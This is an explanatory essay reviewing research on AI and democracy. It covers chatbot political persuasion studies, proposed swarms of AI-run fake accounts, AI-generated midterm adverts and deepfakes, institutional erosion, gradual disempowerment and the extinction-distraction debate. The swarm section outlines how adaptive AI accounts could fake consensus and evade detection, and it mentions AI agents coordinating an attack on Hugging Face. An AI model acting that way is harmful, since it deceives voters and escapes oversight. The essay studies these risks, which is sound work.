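In December 2025, the journal *Science* published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the largest test so far of political persuasion by AI. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group. A typical conversation lasted about nine minutes.

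A conversation with GPT-4o had a 41 percent larger effect than a 200-word text by the same model. More than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Personalisation added less than one point on average, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring messages to each person's personality and background. Training models further to persuade increased the effect by up to 51 percent, and the right instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the best methods, opinions moved by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start.

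The more persuasive versions were also less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to fill its arguments with information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent, and hardly anybody can check twenty claims in nine minutes. A model that has to produce one fact after another may run out of true ones, so the drop does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. But it does mean that anyone who tunes a chatbot only for persuasion is likely to get a less truthful one, even without wanting it to lie.

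An earlier study by Costello and colleagues, described by Simon and Altay, is more reassuring. A chatbot greatly reduced people's belief in false conspiracy theories, but not in a real one, the CIA's MK-Ultra programme of experiments on people. This suggests that models are more persuasive when the evidence supports them. The two findings are compatible, since a chatbot can be most persuasive when it is right and still persuade people when a third of its claims are wrong.

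Opinions about issues are easier to change than opinions about candidates. In a study in Nature, also from December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to chatbots that argued for one side in a real election. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

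None of this shows whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. In 2025 Simon and Altay wrote that language models were not necessarily more effective than the best existing messages. That claim is hard to maintain after the June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI outdid champion debaters and professional canvassers, though the preprint has not been peer reviewed. The comparison with canvassers matters more than the debates because it measured behaviour, in the form of real donations, while the debates measured opinions reported on a slider.

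### Why a laboratory effect may not reach an election

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, usually for pay. Outside a study, people can close the chat. Chen and colleagues, whom Simon and Altay quote, found that AI could match human persuaders only "under ideal conditions of forced exposure", and that traditional campaign methods were still much easier to use on a large scale.

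As a rough calculation, suppose a conversation with a chatbot moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a campaign persuades one voter in a hundred to have one, and a third of the effect lasts until election day. The average voter then moves by about 0.03 points. The opposing campaign can use chatbots too, which would cancel part of that effect. People can also change their minds about an issue, for example rail fares, without changing their vote.

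Recruitment would stop being an obstacle if people went to chatbots for political advice on their own, but so far few Americans do. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In two collections of chatbot conversations, between 5 and 18 percent of queries were political, and most of those were requests for facts, such as the election date, rather than for advice on how to vote.

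Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible, and found that the answers were generally accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time. Accuracy was lower for questions in Spanish. An error rate of 5 to 8 percent is low for casual questions but rather high for questions about voting, because a person who goes to the wrong polling station can lose their vote without being persuaded of anything.

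The company behind a popular chatbot could also tilt its answers deliberately. Simon and Altay say they cannot rule this out, but they expect people would notice all but the subtlest attempts and a backlash would follow. They may be too confident, because a tilt of one or two points on a few issues would be subtle and would reach everyone who asked about them.

### Swarms of AI accounts

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and 21 co-authors warned about a different way around the exposure problem. The co-authors include Nick Bostrom and Gary Marcus, who disagree about much else in AI.

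Older networks of fake accounts are fairly easy to detect because they post the same message over and over. In a swarm, each account would have its own personality and a memory of what it had said. The accounts would join real online communities, test which messages worked, share the results and adapt, with very little human supervision. The aim would be to make an opinion look common. People take cues from what others seem to believe, so a hundred apparently independent accounts might persuade people whom a single advert would not. Swarms could also fill the web with text for future language models to learn from.

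The article warns about what AI agents could soon do, most of which had not been observed when the article appeared. The coordination it describes is realistic, since OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages before and during the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether AI agents could also convince people that they were neighbours.

A partly similar case appeared in the American midterms, the elections to Congress and many state offices held halfway through a president's term. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, describes an analysis by Cyabra, which sells social media monitoring. Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts on six races between 31 August and 19 October and judged that roughly one in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity. One account in Kansas had posted nearly 11,000 times since April.

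Hardly anyone saw these posts. According to Cyabra, posts by real users drew 99.8 percent of views on X. This supports Simon and Altay's argument about exposure, though an average over all views may hide places where fake accounts are concentrated. In Georgia, fake accounts wrote a quarter of the replies to posts by two candidates for governor, so a voter who opened the replies would have seen many of them. Cyabra could not establish who ran the networks and found no evidence that they had changed votes. Not all of the posts were AI-generated, since real people wrote some under false identities, and much of the activity came from the older, repetitive kind of fake account rather than a swarm.

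### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

The forecasts for 2024 were mostly about anonymous forgers and foreign governments. In 2026 the most visible users of AI fakes were American campaigns and the political groups that supported them, and many published the fakes under their own names.

The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, whose researchers at Wesleyan University track political advertising. To find adverts that AI had generated or enhanced, they followed news reports, looked for AI disclaimers and watched for deepfakes. The project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reported that at least $19.7 million had been spent on such adverts by late May. By early September, its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had found 164 of them, with spending of just under $80 million.

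Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the final total was at least $187 million, more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024. The comparison probably exaggerates the growth, because the project described its search for AI adverts as new in May 2026 and may have missed more of them in 2024. The project also considers its 2026 figures an undercount. But the 2024 total was less than $50,000, so the increase would still be large after adding any plausible number of missed adverts.

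Lower production costs help to explain this. According to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026), the advert maker Fred Davis said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film could now be made for $200,000. This is one man's estimate, and IBTimes got it through two other publications. But it fits the first two links of the chain, which therefore held much better in 2026 than in 2024. Campaigns could also get around the exposure problem by paying for airtime.

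Not all of these adverts were misinformation. One showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians hiding inside a Trojan horse with a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM", which nobody could have mistaken for news footage. Another showed a realistic El-Sayed with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, national Republicans released a video that showed the Democrat James Talarico reading out his old tweets and adding remarks he had never made. The fact-checker PolitiFact reported that the group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made adverts mocking Talarico within several days.

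Only 27 percent of the AI adverts found by mid-October carried a disclaimer, IBTimes UK reported. The El-Sayed advert with the cards had one, but a researcher quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) said that disclaimers do not seem to stop false adverts from persuading voters. Asking a chatbot whether an advert is real is not a good alternative. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested several chatbots between February and August, and most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. The chatbots did consistently reject election conspiracy theories.

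KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) offers thin evidence that the adverts failed to sway voters. It cites the opinions of strategists and voters, and the fact that many of the Republicans who benefited from more than 90 percent of the spending lost. One voter remembered thinking that the adverts were "so clearly fake" and could not recall anything else about them.

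A candidate's defeat does not prove that an advert failed. The president's party usually does badly in midterms, and some of these candidates might have lost by more without AI. The Texas Senate race shows how little can be learned from results alone. In the Republican primary, an advert supporting Ken Paxton showed his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. His campaign and its supporters then made several deepfakes of Talarico, and Paxton lost. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar groups of voters who did and did not see the adverts, as they did with ordinary advertising.

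Strategists told KPBS that campaigns will keep using AI, and one expects AI-made adverts to be indistinguishable from real footage by 2028. Talarico had already begun ending his own adverts with the line "Made by humans, not A.I." Viewers cannot check that claim, and the same uncertainty about what is real allows politicians to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

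## Can AI weaken institutions even when it works as intended?

Some critics worry that AI can do harm even when its output may be accurate and its use lawful. Better fact-checking would help against misinformation, but it can't prevent this kind of harm. A university, for example, could give every student a reliable AI tutor and turn out graduates who cannot do research without one. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026) introduces an interview with Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, two law professors who argue that AI mostly erodes institutions while working exactly as intended.

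*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026) uses "institution" for the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, education or journalism, and "organisation" for the hospitals, schools and newspapers that put them into practice.

A news organization can do well while journalism does badly, or the reverse. A newspaper that publishes twice as many articles with half the staff may do very well as a business even though its reporters have stopped checking facts. Journalism survived the closure of four newspapers, including the New York Herald Tribune, which a typesetters' strike against new technology helped to cause, according to the legal scholar Paul Horwitz in Jotwell.

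### Doubt about true evidence

Courts and newspapers can hold people to account only if the public accepts good evidence. Deepfakes make that evidence easier to dismiss, because anyone caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, named this the "liar's dividend" and pointed out that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so a campaign to warn voters about forgeries can also help liars.

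The liar's dividend, the benefit of being able to dismiss real evidence as fake, depends on how common people believe fakes to be. Suppose politicians deny every damaging video, genuine or not. Viewers who think 2 percent of such videos are fake will still be 98 percent sure that any given one is real. If they come to think 30 percent are fake, they will be only 70 percent sure, even if the true figure is still 2 percent.

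Politicians dismissed evidence as fake before AI fakes were convincing. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. In Gabon, a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals fake, in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. Some saw no response from the politician. Others saw a rebuttal, invented by the researchers, calling the report false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

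The table shows how much each rebuttal raised support for the politician, compared with silence, in a February 2021 experiment and a November 2022 repeat. The figures are in standard deviations, and researchers in this field consider 0.2 a medium-sized effect.

| Rebuttal | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
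| Opponents are behind this | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw a rebuttal, 32 to 34 percent said so. Even supporters of the other party became a little less hostile.

Lying worked better than apologising and at least as well as a plain denial, though Schiff and colleagues do not claim that it was clearly better than a denial. Politicians could deny things long before deepfakes existed, so part of what the experiments measured may be the benefit of denial in general.

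The results for video are more encouraging, but both experiments took place before today's video generators existed. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent in the earlier experiment to 8 percent in the later one, and the only gain against video came in the later one. Growing awareness might explain that gain, but so might the timing, because the later experiment took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high.

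None of the rebuttals reduced trust in the media. However, only 23 to 33 percent of people in the groups that saw no rebuttal trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. The experiments show that a lie can help a politician keep support, but they do not show that it damages journalism as an institution.

#### The Harris crowd photograph

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that his opponent, Kamala Harris, had "A.I.'d" a photograph of the crowd waiting at her plane, and that nobody had been there. The crowd was real. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) explains that thousands of people saw it and journalists took their own pictures. Others had argued that the photograph must be fake because the side of the plane did not reflect the crowd, but the plane was at an angle to it.

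Jackson and Conroy note that Trump was denying his opponent's popularity rather than escaping blame, so this was not quite the usual liar's dividend. His claim was also unusually easy to refute because a crowd had witnessed the event. A recording of two people in an office has no such witnesses, and some of the experts Jackson and Conroy consulted described automated detection tools as less accurate than a coin flip.

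The experts agreed more widely on the danger of declining public confidence in news and institutions than on any other. One thought that people might give up on working out the truth if it became too tiring. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and they predate most of the year's elections.

### Decay from within

Hartzog and Silbey are more worried about what happens when judges, teachers and editors use AI themselves. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and base the claim on the systems' affordances, meaning the uses their design encourages. The design of a mug, for example, encourages people to drink from it. Hartzog and Silbey argue that the design of AI encourages people to hand over their thinking, and that this does harm in several ways.

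AI erodes an institution's expertise. If a program seems good enough, an organisation under financial pressure will use it to replace people. Those people lose practice and no longer pass on what they know to a successor. If the program makes mistakes, the remaining staff have to find and correct them. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that the institution is worse off whether the AI is right or wrong. Their theory is hard to refute because no level of accuracy would count against it, although the amount of harm could still vary greatly.

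AI also hides choices that people ought to make openly. When a program decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient may learn that the cost has gone up but not why. A program also will not refuse an order on principle. Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack, which was a false alarm from his early-warning system.

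Finally, AI isolates people. Someone who consults a flattering chatbot instead of a colleague gets less practice at handling disagreement. Institutions need that practice, because their members change the rules by arguing about them.

#### A sentence that nobody can explain

In one of Hartzog and Silbey's imagined cases, a judge gives a defendant convicted of fraud a far longer sentence than the prosecutor recommended or than similar defendants have recently received. The judge explains that her AI system is free of bias and calculates the best length of sentence, though nobody knows how.

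Suppose an AI system recommends criminal sentences without giving reasons, and each sentence is the one a wise judge would have chosen after long thought. The defendant still has no reasoning to dispute. An appeal court cannot check whether the system improperly considered something such as the defendant's neighbourhood. Lawyers cannot tell their next client what to expect. And a new judge who has only ever approved the system's recommendations never learns to decide whether someone has taken responsibility for a crime, so she is unlikely to notice when the system fails.

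A court that used AI to decide sentences might look better as an organisation, with shorter queues and more consistent sentences. But if the court could not explain those sentences, the rule of law would be weaker, because the rule of law requires the state to give reasons when it uses force against someone.

Real courts have been more cautious. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in the case of Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sentenced to six years in prison after seeing a computer-generated score of how likely he was to reoffend. The company behind the score kept its formula secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about their limits. The legal system had noticed the problem and made rules for it, as a healthy institution does, but Loomis never found out how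 the company had calculated his score.

### What the critics reply

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, asks what AI is supposed to be worse than. In an abstract that appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare it with institutions as they ought to function. Real judges are sometimes hurried and give poor reasons. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between a chatbot and no help at all. (Perlman disclosed that Claude helped him draft the reply, which Horwitz plainly enjoys, but it doesn't affect the argument.)

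Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time". This is a strong objection to the claim that AI will destroy institutions, but a weaker one to the claim that AI harms them, because a court that already explains itself badly could still get worse.

Horwitz doubts that AI started the decline. He thinks respect for roles and hierarchy was already fading in 2020, when reporters at the New York Times protested against the editor of its separate opinion section, James Bennet, and the publisher gave in. On this view, AI speeds up a decline that has other causes, which would make AI's contribution hard to measure.

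Another reply is that institutions adapt. Newspapers replaced typewriters with computers, and Horwitz agrees that institutions often gain from such changes. But editors still decided which stories to print, so the comparison with AI depends on whether people keep making such judgements. The case for new jobs similarly depends on whether people keep the tasks that need a human brain.

Critics also object that the paper draws conclusions about all AI from particular designs. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises it warmly but wishes the title had said "generative AI", because its argument applies to current approaches and not every possible one. The paper also covers systems other than generative AI, such as facial recognition and programs that moderate online posts, and these do not share all the same faults. A risk score does not flatter people as a chatbot can, but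 a chatbot can offer reasons for its answer, although they may not be what produced it. The paper's claim that AI rarely produces original ideas is also much less convincing now, given the mathematics that OpenAI's unreleased model has since produced.

Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the case for tools made for one institution instead of general-purpose AI. A court could use a program that finds comparable past sentences and leaves the judge to decide and explain. If such tools work, the "death sentence" applies only to bad designs and careless use. According to the paper, such safeguards are unlikely to last, because people who are short of time or money take shortcuts. Researchers could test this disagreement, for instance by finding out whether Wisconsin's judges still decide for themselves or have come to follow the scores.

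#### What has anyone measured?

There is little evidence so far that AI weakens institutions when it works as intended. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI-made work that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of the people who had received some, 54 percent thought less of the sender's creativity and 42 percent trusted the sender less. This is some evidence that AI can worsen relations between colleagues, but it concerns bad output, so it can't show that good output does harm too.

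In a 2025 study, doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI before the centres began using it. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they still did without it. The AI worked as intended, but the doctors seem to have lost some of their own skill.

The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. Patients could also be better off overall if AI-assisted examinations find more growths than doctors found alone. Fading skill is only the beginning of the process Hartzog and Silbey describe. For the later stages, in which a court or profession loses legitimacy, they rely mainly on imagined cases and social theory.

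### Loss of leverage

A government might also neglect people because it no longer needs them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on human work, which gives the people who run them a reason to keep workers alive, educated and reasonably content.

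The economy depends on people as both workers and customers, but we rarely notice because we have never lived without this dependence. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the customer earns money by working too. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI did the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

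Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from taxes on workers' wages and spending. A year-long strike by half of those workers would cost it at least £40 billion. If AI profits later supplied £90 billion and workers only £10 billion, the same strike would cost about £5 billion. The government would then have much less to fear from ignoring its citizens, even though they could all still vote.

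AI can weaken institutions without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Successful companies can then use their profits to lobby for rules that let them replace more people. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, so people become less useful even before the AI is ready.

The argument joins two concerns that people usually discuss separately, automation and loss of control. It begins with AI displacing people and ends with people unable to correct the systems that govern their lives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path, from capable AI to lost jobs to people who cannot afford to live. This outcome does not require any AI system to disobey its owner, so making every system obedient would not prevent it. It also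 does not require the sudden collapse that ends Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario. Output could grow the whole time, and people could even be rich, while they had less and less say over what the economy is for.

### Would people really lose their influence?

The most obvious objection is that the argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human labour, which has not happened. The American payroll data described earlier show that employment has grown since 2022. Taxes on personal income and payrolls supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in 2024, although some of the taxed income came from investments. People therefore still have their economic leverage, though these figures do not show whether they will keep it.

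Votes may also matter more than the argument implies. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them. British textile workers were indispensable in 1812, but most could not vote, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that today's workers support pensions because they expect to grow old, and that strikes helped workers win the vote.

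Every citizen could also hold shares in the AI, which would give them an income and some power over companies without having to work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or a basic income could keep people comfortable, but they expect AI systems to make more and more of the decisions, at a speed and scale owners could not follow. That is plausible for daily business, but it is less clear why shareholders could not still set the overall aims, as they do now in companies whose daily business they don't understand.

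*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for leaving out the mechanisms they need. The criticism seems harsh on the economic part, where Kulveit and colleagues describe competition, weak regulation and the ease of copying AI systems. It is more justified for their claim that the loss would be permanent. They argue that companies, states and culture would each block attempts to repair the others, but a government that still held honest elections could change its tax and ownership laws after a bad decade.

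Countries that depend on oil offer a partial test of this argument, because their governments also collect much of their money without needing most people's work. Many of them are autocracies, which fits the argument. Norway is a democracy, but it had an elected parliament and independent courts long before it found oil in 1969. If that is why Norway stayed democratic, whether a country can keep its government accountable may depend on how strong its institutions are before AI takes over much of the work.

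## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

People who worry about what AI is doing to workers, courts and voters often complain that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. This argument became common in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to an editorial in the journal Nature, quotes the editors' advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

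The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark, gave one of the fairest versions of the argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. He thought most of the people who signed the warning were sincere. But he argued that it costs AI companies far less to discuss a hypothetical threat than to deal with biased systems, surveillance and lost jobs, and he expected the campaign on extinction risk to produce mainly vague white papers and workshops. He accepted that people can in theory attend to both kinds of danger, but said that in practice "money and attention are finite".

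Calo also suspected that talk of extinction benefits the industry. That may be true, but companies can also benefit from arguing that such talk distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues include Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among the people who have made that argument.

The argument has at least four versions, and each needs different evidence.

| What the warnings draw away | What would show it |
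|---|---|
| Public concern | People worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction |
| Research money | Funders move grants from present harms to extinction |
| Press coverage | Stories about extinction replace stories about present harms |
| Legislators' time | Lawmakers drop or delay bills on present harms |

Warnings of extinction can distract politicians from present harms without distracting the public. For example, voters might worry about biased software as much as ever while their parliament spends its only AI debate of the year on superintelligence.

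### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Only the claim that extinction warnings reduce public concern about present harms has had a large direct test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

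Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed these ratings. A dagger marks results that stayed statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

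| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28† | | +0.25† |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1–5) | +0.18† | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first study it rose. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

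Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study favours the distraction argument. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would pass an unadjusted threshold by chance. The third study was larger and found no fall, so the 0.42 was probably noise. However, the third study had no British participants, so nobody has checked whether the fall was real in Britain.

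Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which is surprising if existential risks include human extinction. Perhaps they found it hard to judge the impact of something they did not expect to happen.

The experiments have other limits. Participants saw only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of following the news. They could also give every danger a ten, while a minister with one slot in the parliamentary timetable has to leave something out. And the experiments tested readers, not the editors who decide what to print or the officials who award grants.

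The article's title therefore claims more than the experiments can show. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding and regulation.

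### Money, coverage and legislation

The evidence on the other versions is much weaker. Swoboda and colleagues examine four supposed effects of talk about extinction: more investment and hype, the dominance of technology executives in policy debates, companies' emphasis on future risks, and politicians' attention to future AI. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts from anything. For example, investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm.

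People who doubt that extinction warnings distract from present harms find their best evidence in what politicians did. In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. The following year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. If talk of extinction had dominated his thinking, he would have signed the bill on catastrophic risks and vetoed those on deepfakes.

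The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues compare it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming because countries can deal with local pollution themselves. This is a reasonable defence of one summit, but misinformation and biased software cross borders too. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

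Organisations that work on present harms did not obviously lose money either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

Rising grants for work on present harms do not rule out distraction, though, because total funding was rising too. Suppose funders spend £100 million on the dangers of AI, £60 million of it on present harms. If the total doubles and present harms receive £80 million, their share falls from 60 to 40 percent even though their funding has grown. Whether that counts as distraction depends on what funders would have done without the warnings, which a list of grants cannot show.

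To find out whether warnings of extinction reduce press coverage of present harms, somebody would need to count stories about each over several years. Google searches are a poor substitute because they measure what readers look for. Swoboda and colleagues note that searches related to AI ethics and present harms held steady or grew as warnings of extinction spread, but interest in almost everything about AI grew after ChatGPT's release.

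They judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported" but accept that some trade-offs exist. A person worried about bias may want developers to spend time cleaning up training data, which a person worried about extinction may consider useless. Other measures, such as independent audits, could address both concerns.

### The case for speaking of specific harms

The distraction argument assumes that warnings of extinction hold people's attention. Some people who fear extinction have concluded that these warnings don't. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand rules against catastrophic risks, but they advise campaigners to start by talking about jobs and children.

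Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid progress feel unrealistic. Few people would guess, for example, that something that doubles every four months is 512 times as large after three years. People also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Research in other fields supports all three reasons, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

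Their second source is search data. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when news outlets reported on the death of a 16-year-old Californian, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. If extinction attracted so little interest, it can't have distracted the public much from other issues.

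In October 2025 they also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make them sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which were the most and least persuasive. Everyone therefore saw each message about three times.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

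This is useful evidence about the order of the themes, but it does not show that any message works. Extinction could come last even if messages about it would lead 35 people in 100 to sign a petition and messages about jobs would lead 40. Three messages are also a small sample of what people could say on a theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

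Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups weaken the case for focusing on jobs. Participants cared a great deal about work but rarely connected it with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Even a very concrete worry may not lead people to write to their representatives.

### Later tests of AI messages

Focus groups in summer 2026 support part of this advice and complicate the rest. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to a script. Engagious recommends starting with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and raising catastrophe later.

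In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence of the danger of catastrophe. The warnings were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, Engagious replaced them with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified and no longer found the danger implausible.

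Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It dropped an unconvincing claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the Hugging Face story. Still, the result fits Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation better than their ranking of themes. They argue that vivid, real events make a danger easier to believe. Campaigners warning of extinction had few such events to cite in 2025, which made their warnings less convincing, but by the summer of 2026 they had an example.

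Appeals to authority have also done badly elsewhere. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the argument from expert opinion did least to raise people's estimates of the danger, while arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did most. This is a problem for open letters, which rely mainly on the names of their signatories.

Some results favour talking about catastrophe directly. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 percent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks and 56 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation, though some may have overstated the article's effect to be polite. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk about Soares's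 own book. After the talk, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent, but people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of the public.

Some electoral research supports the case for messages about jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called the accompanying poll "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". Messages that win votes for a party also may not get people to act on AI.

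One of Blue Rose's example scripts claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. That goes far beyond Amodei's forecast about entry-level office work, let alone the employment figures so far. A message about jobs can be as speculative as one about extinction and still score well in tests of persuasion.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed American voters quotations without naming the speakers. Forty-four percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man", and 32 percent agreed with Andreessen's praise of AI. None of the quotations warned of extinction, so the survey cannot show whether such a warning works better than Hawley's.

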